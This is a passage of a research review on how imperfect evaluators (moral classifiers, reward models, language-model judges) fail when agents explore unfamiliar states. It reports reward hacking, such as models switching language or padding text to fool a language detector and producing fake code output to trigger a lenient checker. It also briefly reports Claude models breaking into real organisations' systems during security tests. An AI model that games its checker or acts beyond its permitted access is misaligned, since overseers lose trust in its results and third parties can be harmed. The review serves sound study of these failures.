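| 40% | 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 30% | 13.2% |

The error rate rises almost sixfold although the evaluator is unchanged. If the training data had the same 1% mix, C is 40 and the bound allows an error of 91%, far above the actual 13.2%. Tang and colleagues' version allows 61%. Such bounds are loose because they have to cover the worst case, in which the evaluator's mistakes occur in the states that the agent over-visits.

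That worst case isn't just an artefact of the proof. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study ways of picking one of a language model's responses with an imperfect reward model. Whatever the method, they prove, there are cases in which it falls short of a good policy by at least

¼ √(C* ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's usual responses, and C* measures how poorly those responses cover the good policy's. Chen and Jiang (2019) prove in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that learning from stored data also needs some limit on the shift between distributions. So without further assumptions about the evaluator, no proof can guarantee its accuracy on unfamiliar cases from a test on familiar ones.

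### How training finds the errors

The average error rate understates the problem, because training favours some errors over others. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation has ten harmful options, and the evaluator wrongly approves each independently with probability 0.3. The chance that it rejects all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so an agent that tries them all has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that the evaluator approves.

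The chance of at least one wrong approval depends heavily on whether the evaluator's errors are independent. If a single misunderstanding decides all ten judgements, they are all right or all wrong, and the chance stays at 30%. A real evaluator's errors probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. But an agent in a long training run gets far more than ten tries. Even with a 1% error rate, 300 independent harmful options give about a 95% chance of at least one wrong approval.

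GRPO, a common method for training language models, shows what happens next. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward r into an *advantage*:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses in a group are harmful and the evaluator wrongly approves one, rewards of 1 and 0 give the approved response an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the evaluator had correctly rejected all eight, every reward would be the same and the model would learn nothing from the group. Everything the model learns from this group therefore comes from the evaluator's mistake, and the model goes on to produce more responses like the approved one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies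 of faulty automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

Selection can do damage even without training. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models attempt programming problems until a solution passed a set of tests, then checked the accepted solutions against more thorough tests. More attempts raise the chance that some solution passes, but they cannot make any given wrong solution less likely to pass. When buggy solutions were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

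The same arithmetic gives a worse result when most of an agent's ideas are harmful. Suppose 90% are harmful, and the evaluator approves 30% of the harmful ideas and 98% of the acceptable ones. Then 73% of the ideas it approves are harmful, even though it misjudges fewer than a third of the ideas it sees.

Huang and colleagues tested a slightly different procedure, in which a language model writes N answers to a school mathematics problem and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers stayed high. Nobody had trained the language model against this reward model, so it could not have learned the reward model's weaknesses, and accuracy fell simply because the top-scoring answer was picked from a larger pool.

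### Condemned states drop out of sight

A different loop forms when the classifier wrongly labels a good action as bad. Suppose a moral classifier has learned from many examples that people object when a robot grabs them. The robot finds an unconscious adult lying face down in shallow water, and the classifier labels pulling them out as wrong. After a few penalties, the robot learns to drive past. Its logs then contain no rescues for anyone to review, and if the designers retrain the classifier on those logs, no example will correct the error.

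Lenders have a well-studied version of this problem. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* that a bank must make a loan to learn whether the customer will repay it. If the bank's model wrongly rejects a group of good customers, the bank never gets the repayment data that would reveal the error. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that the error can persist even with continual feedback, because all of it comes from customers the model accepted.

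Better learning rules don't necessarily remove the bias. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* models individuals who learn optimally when to take a risk. A substantial number still become too pessimistic, and very few too optimistic, because cautious individuals stop collecting evidence. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* examines the related "hot stove effect", in which early bad results drive a learner away from a risky option permanently. In its simulations, the effect was stronger in learners that weighted recent experience heavily or explored little.

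More exploration corrects these errors only if another try brings new information. A bank that lends to a customer it would normally reject finds out whether the customer repays. But when a robot makes a random move towards the person in the water, the same classifier penalises it again, which reinforces the error.

The banking analogy also fails for wrong approvals. A bank learns that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower defaults, but nothing similar reveals the error when an evaluator wrongly approves driving over the blanket. False approvals do at least fill the logs with examples that a reviewer could catch, whereas wrongly condemned actions are missing from the logs.

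Agents sometimes find a way around a condemnation. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. But Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects everything in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there and cannot improve. The robot would have the same problem if the classifier condemned every way of touching the person in the water.

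### Harm during training and harm afterwards

An exploring agent can do immediate harm, and it can also learn a wrong lesson and act on it for years. A robot training in a real nursery might drive over a covered baby once. If someone sees this and corrects the evaluator, the robot may never do it again, but the baby has still been hurt.

In a simulator, the same move hurts nobody, but the classifier still approves it and the approval still changes the policy. When the designers move the trained robot to a real nursery, it still has the habit of driving over blankets. Because simulated steps use few resources and look harmless, designers may also allow far more exploration than they would in a real room, which gives the robot more chances to find moves that the classifier wrongly approves.

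A simulator's program records whether there was a baby under the blanket, so designers can compare those records with the evaluator's scores and find the mistake before anyone gets hurt. But they have to think of simulating a baby under a blanket, and someone still has to judge the cases that no simple record can settle.

### Does undirected error average out?

If the agent isn't trying to fool its evaluator, mistakes should fall in both directions, and it is tempting to conclude that they cancel out over a long training run. The best case for this view comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) in *Rate or Fate?*. They model training with GRPO when a checker sometimes errs at random. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad response. In their model it changes at the rate

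dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the share of good responses the checker approves minus the share of bad ones. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise only makes it fall more slowly. If J is negative, bad responses take over. An evaluator that approves 98% of acceptable acts and 30% of harmful ones has a J of 0.68, so by this account the agent should end up behaving well.

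Experiments support much of this. Rad and colleagues found that learning reversed near J = 0 when they randomly corrupted rewards for writing Python programs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of error 5% of the time and 0.869 when it made each kind 30% of the time, though almost every setting had only one run. Tolerance for errors varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B lost about 4 points of accuracy when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

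The argument holds only if, among responses that are equally good or bad, the checker's errors are unrelated to what the responses contain. But a neural network normally gives the same image the same score every time. The classifier approves the route over the blanket on every visit. Its false-approval rate for that route is therefore 100%, and J cannot be positive there, however good the average is.

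An evaluator's errors can also average zero across all states but not across the states the agent chooses. Suppose an agent compares ten equally bad routes, and the evaluator's error on each is a fixed number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent keeps the highest-scoring route, which is overrated by about 1.5 on average. The harms don't cancel either, since a robot that needlessly steers around a doll doesn't make up for hurting a baby.

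Egashira and colleagues tested repeatable errors by changing an exact arithmetic checker to accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly reasoned correctly but stopped improving early. When it was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the exact checker. Random errors, and consistent false rejections that the model could learn to avoid, slowed training but led to about the same final performance as the exact checker.

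The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it would harm the model. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the accepted range to one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up worse. This was probably because training now pushed the model's answers in one direction.

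Phrases that the model rarely used and that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear before they could do much harm. This suggests that an agent may be less likely to learn a wrongly approved act if it seldom tries it. A novelty bonus would weaken this protection by making the agent try rare acts more often.

Naturally occurring errors have sometimes been milder than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. Training did not increase the share of false approvals on average, but close to half of the reward that leaked through gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi add that the evidence on all these questions is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

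Programming may also be unusually forgiving. If a test misses a bug, the correct program and the buggy one both pass, so an agent gets no extra reward for the bug. In the milk room, by contrast, the classifier approves both the careful route and the route over the blanket, but the second is two steps shorter.

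## Moral classifiers and language-model judges on unfamiliar situations

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play text adventure games and used a moral classifier to discourage them from doing wrong as they explored. The classifier was trained on short, labelled scenarios from everyday life, so the situations in the games were very different from its training data.

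### Text adventures with a moral score

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "take nest". The 25 games in this test, which the game company Infocom released in the 1980s, contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in total. Players earn points for solving puzzles and making progress, but in walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

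To measure how agents behave, a team of students learned the games' old programming language, spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, and marked every line where something morally significant happens. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 (such as trespassing or rudeness) to 3 (killing a person). An act counts as bad if it has any bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it. An episode's immorality score is the sum of the seriousness ratings for harms to others. The game logs each wrong as it happens, so no episode goes unreviewed.

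The agent has two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, proposes commands, and a second network estimates the value Q(c, a) of each command a, given the game text c. The moral classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained further on part of a collection of labelled moral scenarios called ETHICS. For each command, it receives a sentence made of the word "I", the command and a full stop, and returns a score f(a) for how immoral the action is. The agent then uses adjusted values:

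Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ if f(a) > τ, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise

The penalty γ is 10 and the cut-off τ is 0.39. The agent picks commands at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q′), so a penalty of 10 makes a flagged command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. This nearly bans flagged commands from the first step, so the agent doesn't have to commit murder to learn that it is penalized. Agents with the classifier did less wrong at every stage of training. But if the classifier misses a wrong action, the action's value is not reduced.

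Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a perfect evaluator, or oracle, which uses the students' marks in place of the classifier's scores.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral evaluator | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Moral classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier reduced immorality with almost no loss of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues write that immorality fell by 64% overall and was lower in 23 of the 25 games, but the figures in their table imply a 39% reduction and show lower immorality in 22 games.

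All these agents played poorly, and from the opening scene they would have met only a small part of each game. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also started them 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through an expert's walkthrough. For the agent with no moral evaluator, this raised the number of distinct moral situations it met by 240%, to 3.4 times as many. When it always started at the beginning, it missed about 70% of the situations in the test. A better explorer would reach more of them by itself, so a test with a weak agent can miss most of the situations the same evaluator would have to judge for a stronger one.

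From the earliest starting point to the latest, the classifier reduced immorality by 41%, 51%, 29%, 22% and 42%, so it did not become steadily less useful deeper in the games. This is weak evidence about how the classifier handles unfamiliar situations, because later scenes are not necessarily further from its training data. For example, a theft in the last room may resemble an everyday scenario more than a puzzle in the first room does.

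### What the oracle gap mixes together

At least four things besides a moral classifier's poor performance in unfamiliar situations contribute to the gap between 1.90 and 0.13.

The classifier received only the command, with no description of the scene. *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the game Zork I in which the player is up a tree, holding a bird's nest with a jewelled egg in it, and the command "drop nest" is marked as minor harm to others. The classifier's only input would have been "I drop nest." Even someone who knew the moral rules perfectly could not have judged that sentence correctly. The oracle uses the game's response to the command.

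The classifier was also weak on the kind of question it was trained to answer. It scored only 63.4% on a hard test set of commonsense moral questions unrelated to games.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the classifier would flag 10% of harmless commands in a sample from the games. A lower cut-off would have caught more immoral commands but also banned more harmless ones. On that sample, the classifier scored an immoral command higher than a harmless one 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so no cut-off could have made it nearly as accurate as the oracle.

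Finally, the students counted any bad aspect, and the ETHICS annotators may have used a different standard. Some of the classifier's "errors" may therefore be disagreements between the two groups of annotators.

The rest is the effect of novelty, which the experiment can't isolate. Testing a version of the classifier that also received the scene description would have helped isolate it, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

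The size of the gap also depends on where the evaluator's judgements are applied. In another version, the agent lost 0.5 points of reward for each flagged action, and its values were otherwise unchanged. Immorality was then 2.15 with the classifier and 1.26 with the oracle, a gap half as large. The gap narrowed because the oracle's correct judgements had less influence on the agent, partly due to the much smaller penalty. The classifier was no better than before.

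### Later agents in the same games

The 2021 rule judges one command at a time, although a harmless command can lead to a place where every option is bad. Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a critic M that predicts the immorality still to come. After each step they train it towards

c + γ M(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the games' annotators marked the action as immoral and 0 if not, and γ is now the discount for later steps. The weight λ on the critic's prediction also changes during training:

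λ ← max(0, λ + α (M − β))

The penalty grows while predicted immorality is above a permitted level β and shrinks when it is below. In Zork I and Witness, the penalized agent did less wrong than an unconstrained one but scored fewer points. In Suspect, it did less wrong and scored the same. The results are curves for a handful of games, with three runs each.

This critic learns from human labels on the states the agent visits, so its training data includes any new states the agent reaches. Outside these games, someone would need to label each new state as the agent reached it. The experiment is therefore a good test of planning to avoid future wrongs, but it doesn't test how an evaluator handles unfamiliar states.

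Sagar, in *Patronus*, scores actions on several moral dimensions. They come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each paired with a vice such as harm or cheating. A language model, Qwen3-14B, labelled the morally significant events in five of the games, and the agent's values became

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σᵢ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

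The weights wᵢ set how much each foundation matters, and a virtuous act raises the value of a command. With equal weights, the agent collected 0.03 units of vice for each percent of the game it completed, compared with 0.09 for an agent with no moral evaluator and 0.10 for one with the 2021 classifier. By this measure the 2021 classifier did not help, although Sagar used fewer games, shorter training and different labels than Hendrycks and colleagues did.

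The comparison favours the new agent because the same labels were used to guide and score it. Sagar checked 150 of these labels by hand, fully agreeing with 70.7% and completely rejecting 19.3%.

One of the errors had a large effect. When the player of Enchanter tries to walk into a dangerous area, the game blocks the move and prints a warning, about quicksand for example. Qwen labelled these moments as care, so each attempt counted as a virtue and raised the value of the command. An agent whose weights imitated the answers of political moderates benefited most. Its care score averaged 2.65 across the five games, but only 0.0025 when Enchanter was excluded, so nearly all of the score came from trying to walk into hazards. This is a real example of the selection effect described earlier.

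### The same dilemma in different words

Most recent research on moral judgement tests language models on written dilemmas, with no agent involved. Some studies change only the wording of the dilemmas, some add circumstances, and some use a new kind of text. Only some of these tests involve unfamiliar situations.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of how wording affects models' moral judgments. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate language model then wrote nearly 30,000 altered versions that kept the central conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

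| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail added, changed or removed | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than asking the same question twice did. Shifting the point of view changed more verdicts, especially when the new version was in the third person, which changed 27.3% of them.

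If both versions deserve the same verdict, a model that changes its verdict is wrong about at least one of them, though the change doesn't show which. A change rate of 24.3% therefore means that the models were wrong at least 12% of the time on average across the two versions. The true error rate could be much higher, because a model that makes the same mistake on both versions doesn't change its verdict.

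The format of the question affected verdicts about as much. On unaltered posts, models changed 22.8% of their verdicts when asked to explain before giving a verdict, and 22.5% when the same instructions were moved to a different part of the prompt. Four models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats.

None of this requires a new moral situation, but it matters for agents because someone has to describe an agent's states in words before a language model can judge them. If designers test a judge on people's first-person stories and then give it third-person logs of what a robot did, many verdicts could change even if the robot never did anything unusual. The effect would be largest in unclear cases. When a model had originally found no one at fault, 54% of the altered versions changed the verdict, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party.

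### Added circumstances

Exploration often leads an agent to perform a familiar act in unusual circumstances, such as driving over a blanket that has a baby under it. Tests that add context to a dilemma come closer to this than tests that reword the dilemma, but their results are harder to interpret because the added context may justify a different judgment.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good. They wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. A person who would never smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Across 22 models, most of these changes raised the probability that a model chose to break the rule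 by 5 to 15 percentage points.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same kinds of addition also raised the same measure by 8 to 12 points, so a shift is not in itself an error. But people responded most to relationships, while most models responded most to stated benefits. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, but the correlation between its shifts and people's was only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of addition. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation was 0.09 when the addition concerned relationships. Twenty dilemmas are too few for precise correlations, but a judge that agrees with people about a plain dilemma may not agree with them once an agent's exploration has added something to it.

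Emotional framing is a cleaner test when the emotion has no bearing on the act. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added feelings to short descriptions of acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Qwen-3-8B's ratings averaged 1.21 points higher with a positive emotion and 1.15 points lower with a negative one. Human raters showed no such systematic shift. In a second set of examples, which paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, the added emotion reversed the models' ranking in up to 20% of cases.

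Larger models generally shifted less, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were among the steadiest. The problem may therefore be smaller in the strongest current models, but designers who need millions of judgements during training have a reason to choose a small, cheap judge.

The effect of context can also build up over a long text. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, had models read long stories of bullying, betrayal and unfairness before answering standard moral questions. Average accuracy fell by 12% to 31%, even though the questions were no less familiar than before, with the largest falls on ambiguous questions and those about vulnerable people. Because the questions have agreed answers, the models were making more errors, not just changing their verdicts. An evaluator that reads the whole record of an agent's episode could have a similar problem if the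 record is long and grim, even when the action being judged is ordinary.

### New kinds of text

Of these tests, a change of domain comes closest to real novelty. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) introduce CHARM, a classifier that detects which moral foundations a text appeals to. They trained it mainly on tweets, Reddit comments and news articles, then tested it on five other collections, including debate arguments, short stories from psychology experiments and Brazilian Instagram comments. They compared it with Mformer, an older classifier trained on the same three main sources, and with MoVa, which prompts a general language model and needs no training on any of the collections.

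Two measures give different impressions of how well the classifiers transferred. AUC measures ranking: it is the probability that a text with a given theme gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 measures decisions. It combines the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and it depends on the cut-off. Averaging Fu and Rizoiu's results over the three main sources and the five outside collections gives:

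| System | AUC, main sources | AUC, outside | F1, main sources | F1, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Mformer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| MoVa | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Both trained classifiers' ranking ability declined less than the quality of their decisions. CHARM lost about 15% of its AUC advantage over guessing and 23% of its F1, while Mformer lost 25% and 32%, respectively.

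F1 also depends on how common each theme is, which varies between collections, so a classifier could score low on an outside collection for reasons unrelated to novelty. However, MoVa did slightly better on the outside collections, which suggests that they were not harder in general and that the trained classifiers scored lower there because the texts were unfamiliar. On average, CHARM had a large lead in F1 on its own sources but no lead outside them. The AUC comparison between systems is less reliable, because Fu and Rizoiu took the figures for Mformer and MoVa from an earlier paper.

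These classifiers detect moral themes and don't judge conduct. A text can appeal to loyalty while defending something terrible. But the difference between ranking and deciding would matter for an ethical evaluator too. Suppose a classifier scores harmful acts at about 0.9 and harmless ones at 0.3 on familiar cases, but at 0.4 and 0.1 in a new setting. It still ranks every harmful act above every harmless one, so an agent that picks the lowest-scoring option will choose a harmless one if there is one, but a filter that blocks anything above 0.5 will let every harmful act through. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their cut-off on commands from the games, which they could do only because they already had moral labels for those commands.

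An unplanned setting can also mislead the model that is acting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The acting models misjudged the setting, so these cases don't test how a separate evaluator would have judged it. The unfamiliar setting was also only part of the problem. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published before the fourth case came to light, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

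### Error along an agent's path

If a classifier's verdict on a new case depends on similar cases in its training data, its errors should become more common as an agent moves away from those cases. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that verdicts depend on similar training cases. They trained two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on everyday situations with moral judgements attached. For each new situation, they ranked a sample of training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representation of the new situation, giving more weight to examples the model had learned well. In 97% to almost 100% of cases, the model was more inclined to apply the judgements from the more similar half of the sample than those from the other half.

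Similarity in this sense can be a poor guide to morality. Descriptions of throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother have little in common, but annotators put both under the same moral theme, the undermining of authority. This may be why more training data did so little to help a small model classify moral themes in another experiment by Liu and colleagues. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, the model's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews approached 100%, but its accuracy on moral themes barely improved on one collection and didn't improve on the other.

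None of the studies discussed here plots an evaluator's moral errors against distance from its training examples along an agent's path. Liu and colleagues used fixed collections of text and did not measure how the error rate changes with that distance. Hendrycks and colleagues plot immorality over the course of training, but an agent's immorality depends on its inclinations as well as on what the classifier misses, so immorality could fall while the classifier's error rate rises.

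Their games already contain most of what such a study would need. A researcher could record the commands an agent considers at each stage of training, measure how far each is from the nearest scenarios in ETHICS, and compare the classifier's outputs with the students' annotations. Running the same agent with and without a novelty bonus would show how much of the classifier's error comes from exploration.

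## Reward models as the agent's behaviour changes

Researchers know more about how reward models fail as an agent's behaviour changes than about how moral classifiers do, mainly because games and mathematics problems have a true score to check the reward model against.

### Training on comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to say consistently which of two things is better than to give each one a number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and these add up to a total R. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the totals for clips A and B into a predicted preference:

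P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [ exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ]

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the clip the person chose. This loss is about 0.05 when P is 95% and about 3 when P is 5%.

Language models use the same formula, with two responses to a prompt instead of two clips. Annotators compare responses written by an initial model. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that the reward model scores highly more likely, so every update moves the language model's outputs away from the ones annotators saw.

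Developers usually limit this drift by subtracting β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original's. If π₁ is the original policy and r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

π(y | x) = π₁(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model writes a certain bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it 5 points and everything else 0. With β = 0.5, the best policy under this formula writes the bad response about 69% of the time. Yet annotators who read 1,000 of the original model's responses would have had about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

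### Early evidence from Atari games

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, which they attribute to the change in the states the agent visited. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and few won.

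This is mainly undirected error. The reward model already captured only half of the game before the agent trained against it, and the agent then learned that half.

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which a new Atari agent trained against a frozen reward model, gives stronger evidence of optimisation against the model. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the original experiment on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Before it was frozen, each reward model had trained alongside an earlier agent and received new comparisons throughout. The new agent did not do significantly better than the earlier one in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward model's score rose as the true score fell.

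A gap that keeps widening like this suggests that training led the agent to behaviour that the reward model overrated more and more. A fixed blind spot, like the one in Pong, wouldn't necessarily make the gap widen.

Ibarz and colleagues included those three games in their test because they are hard to explore. Each frozen model had learned from one agent's experience, and a second agent could easily end up somewhere else in a game with many places to go. Unfamiliar states probably contributed to the collapse, although three games are too few to establish this. The problem persisted only when the feedback was frozen. When annotators kept providing new labels, they could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it often, though the true score sometimes dropped for a while first.

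### Accuracy and confidence on shifted text

Tests on fixed text can isolate undirected error, because no policy has been trained against the reward model. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries and translated the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German.

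They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher score. The model's confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability for the summary it ranks higher. To compare the two, they sorted predictions into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × | average confidence in group m − accuracy in group m |

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and n is the total. A model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points.

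| Text translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the prompts removed about 9%. Training a language model usually changes the responses while the prompts stay the same, so it causes the shift that does more damage. For a robot, both change, because its actions also determine what it sees next.

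LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. With light edits to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy edits, confidence fell as well, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. This better calibration did not mean that the model's judgement had improved. A reward model that is 50% confident and right half the time has a calibration error of zero, but it gives an agent no useful guidance. One that ranks 95% of pairs correctly with only 70% confidence is badly calibrated but could still steer an agent well. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy and confidence separately, rather than combine them into a single figure for "reliability".

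The reward model was worst calibrated when the text had changed only moderately, and an agent's outputs are likely to have changed about that much early in training. However, the experiment covered only one reward model, and it is unclear whether the original human preference still applies once a summary is mostly random words.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Some developers don't train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself on the comparisons. It relies on the formula for the best policy given above, which can be solved for the reward:

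r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ] + a term that is the same for every response to x

The trained model therefore contains an implicit reward model, in which a response scores highly if training made it more likely. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this with the explicit kind, using three language models and three sets of training comparisons. Averaging their results gives:

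| Reward model | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

A test on familiar data would not have revealed the difference between the explicit and implicit reward models, which also affected what a policy learned. Lin and colleagues used each kind of model to label new responses for two more rounds of training, starting from the same policy. The policy trained with the explicit model won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, and the one trained with the implicit model won 11.1%.

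Not all of the ten-point drop for explicit models comes from novelty, because some datasets are harder than others. Comparing models with different training data on the same test set is fairer. On the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations compared by people, a small explicit model scored 70.4% when trained on HH-RLHF and 54.2% when trained on Chatbot Arena, another collection of human comparisons. But on Chatbot Arena's test set, a model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4%, as good as the 74.1% of a model trained on Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger and draws its prompts from many sources, which may have compensated for training and testing on different datasets.

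### Why more of the old data doesn't help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons collected from the original policy at the start may not be enough to prevent these failures.

Their argument starts with a reward model that is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training minimises the average loss on outputs from the original policy π₁, so errors on outputs that π₁ rarely produces add little to that average. As the number of comparisons grows, the loss approaches that of θ°, the best parameters for π₁'s outputs.

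After some updates the policy is π₂, and the reward model has to score π₂'s outputs. Call the best parameters for those outputs θ\*. By definition,

L₂(θ°) ≥ L₂(θ\*)

where L₂ is the average loss on outputs from π₂. The two sides are generally equal only if the policy hasn't changed. More data from π₁ brings the reward model closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. Each later update then follows a reward that is wrong for the current policy, and training may never reach the best policy however long it runs.

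As a simplified example, suppose people want a delivery robot to drive at 2 metres per second, and like it less the further its speed is from that. The reward model can only fit a straight line relating speed to reward. It is trained on comparisons of the original robot's drives, which never exceeded 1 metre per second, so the line slopes upwards. A billion more such comparisons would only make the estimate of the slope more precise. Training then increases the robot's speed to 3 metres per second, where people want it to slow down but the reward model still gives higher rewards for going faster.

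### Weighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the change of policy by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the new policy's outputs. For a pair of responses A and B, the importance weight is

w = [ π₂(A | x) π₂(B | x) ] / [ π₁(A | x) π₁(B | x) ]

If the new policy is four times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts eight times. No new labels are needed, because people's preference between two responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. If the original robot had occasionally driven at 3 metres per second or more, those few drives would dominate the weighted data and tilt the line downwards.

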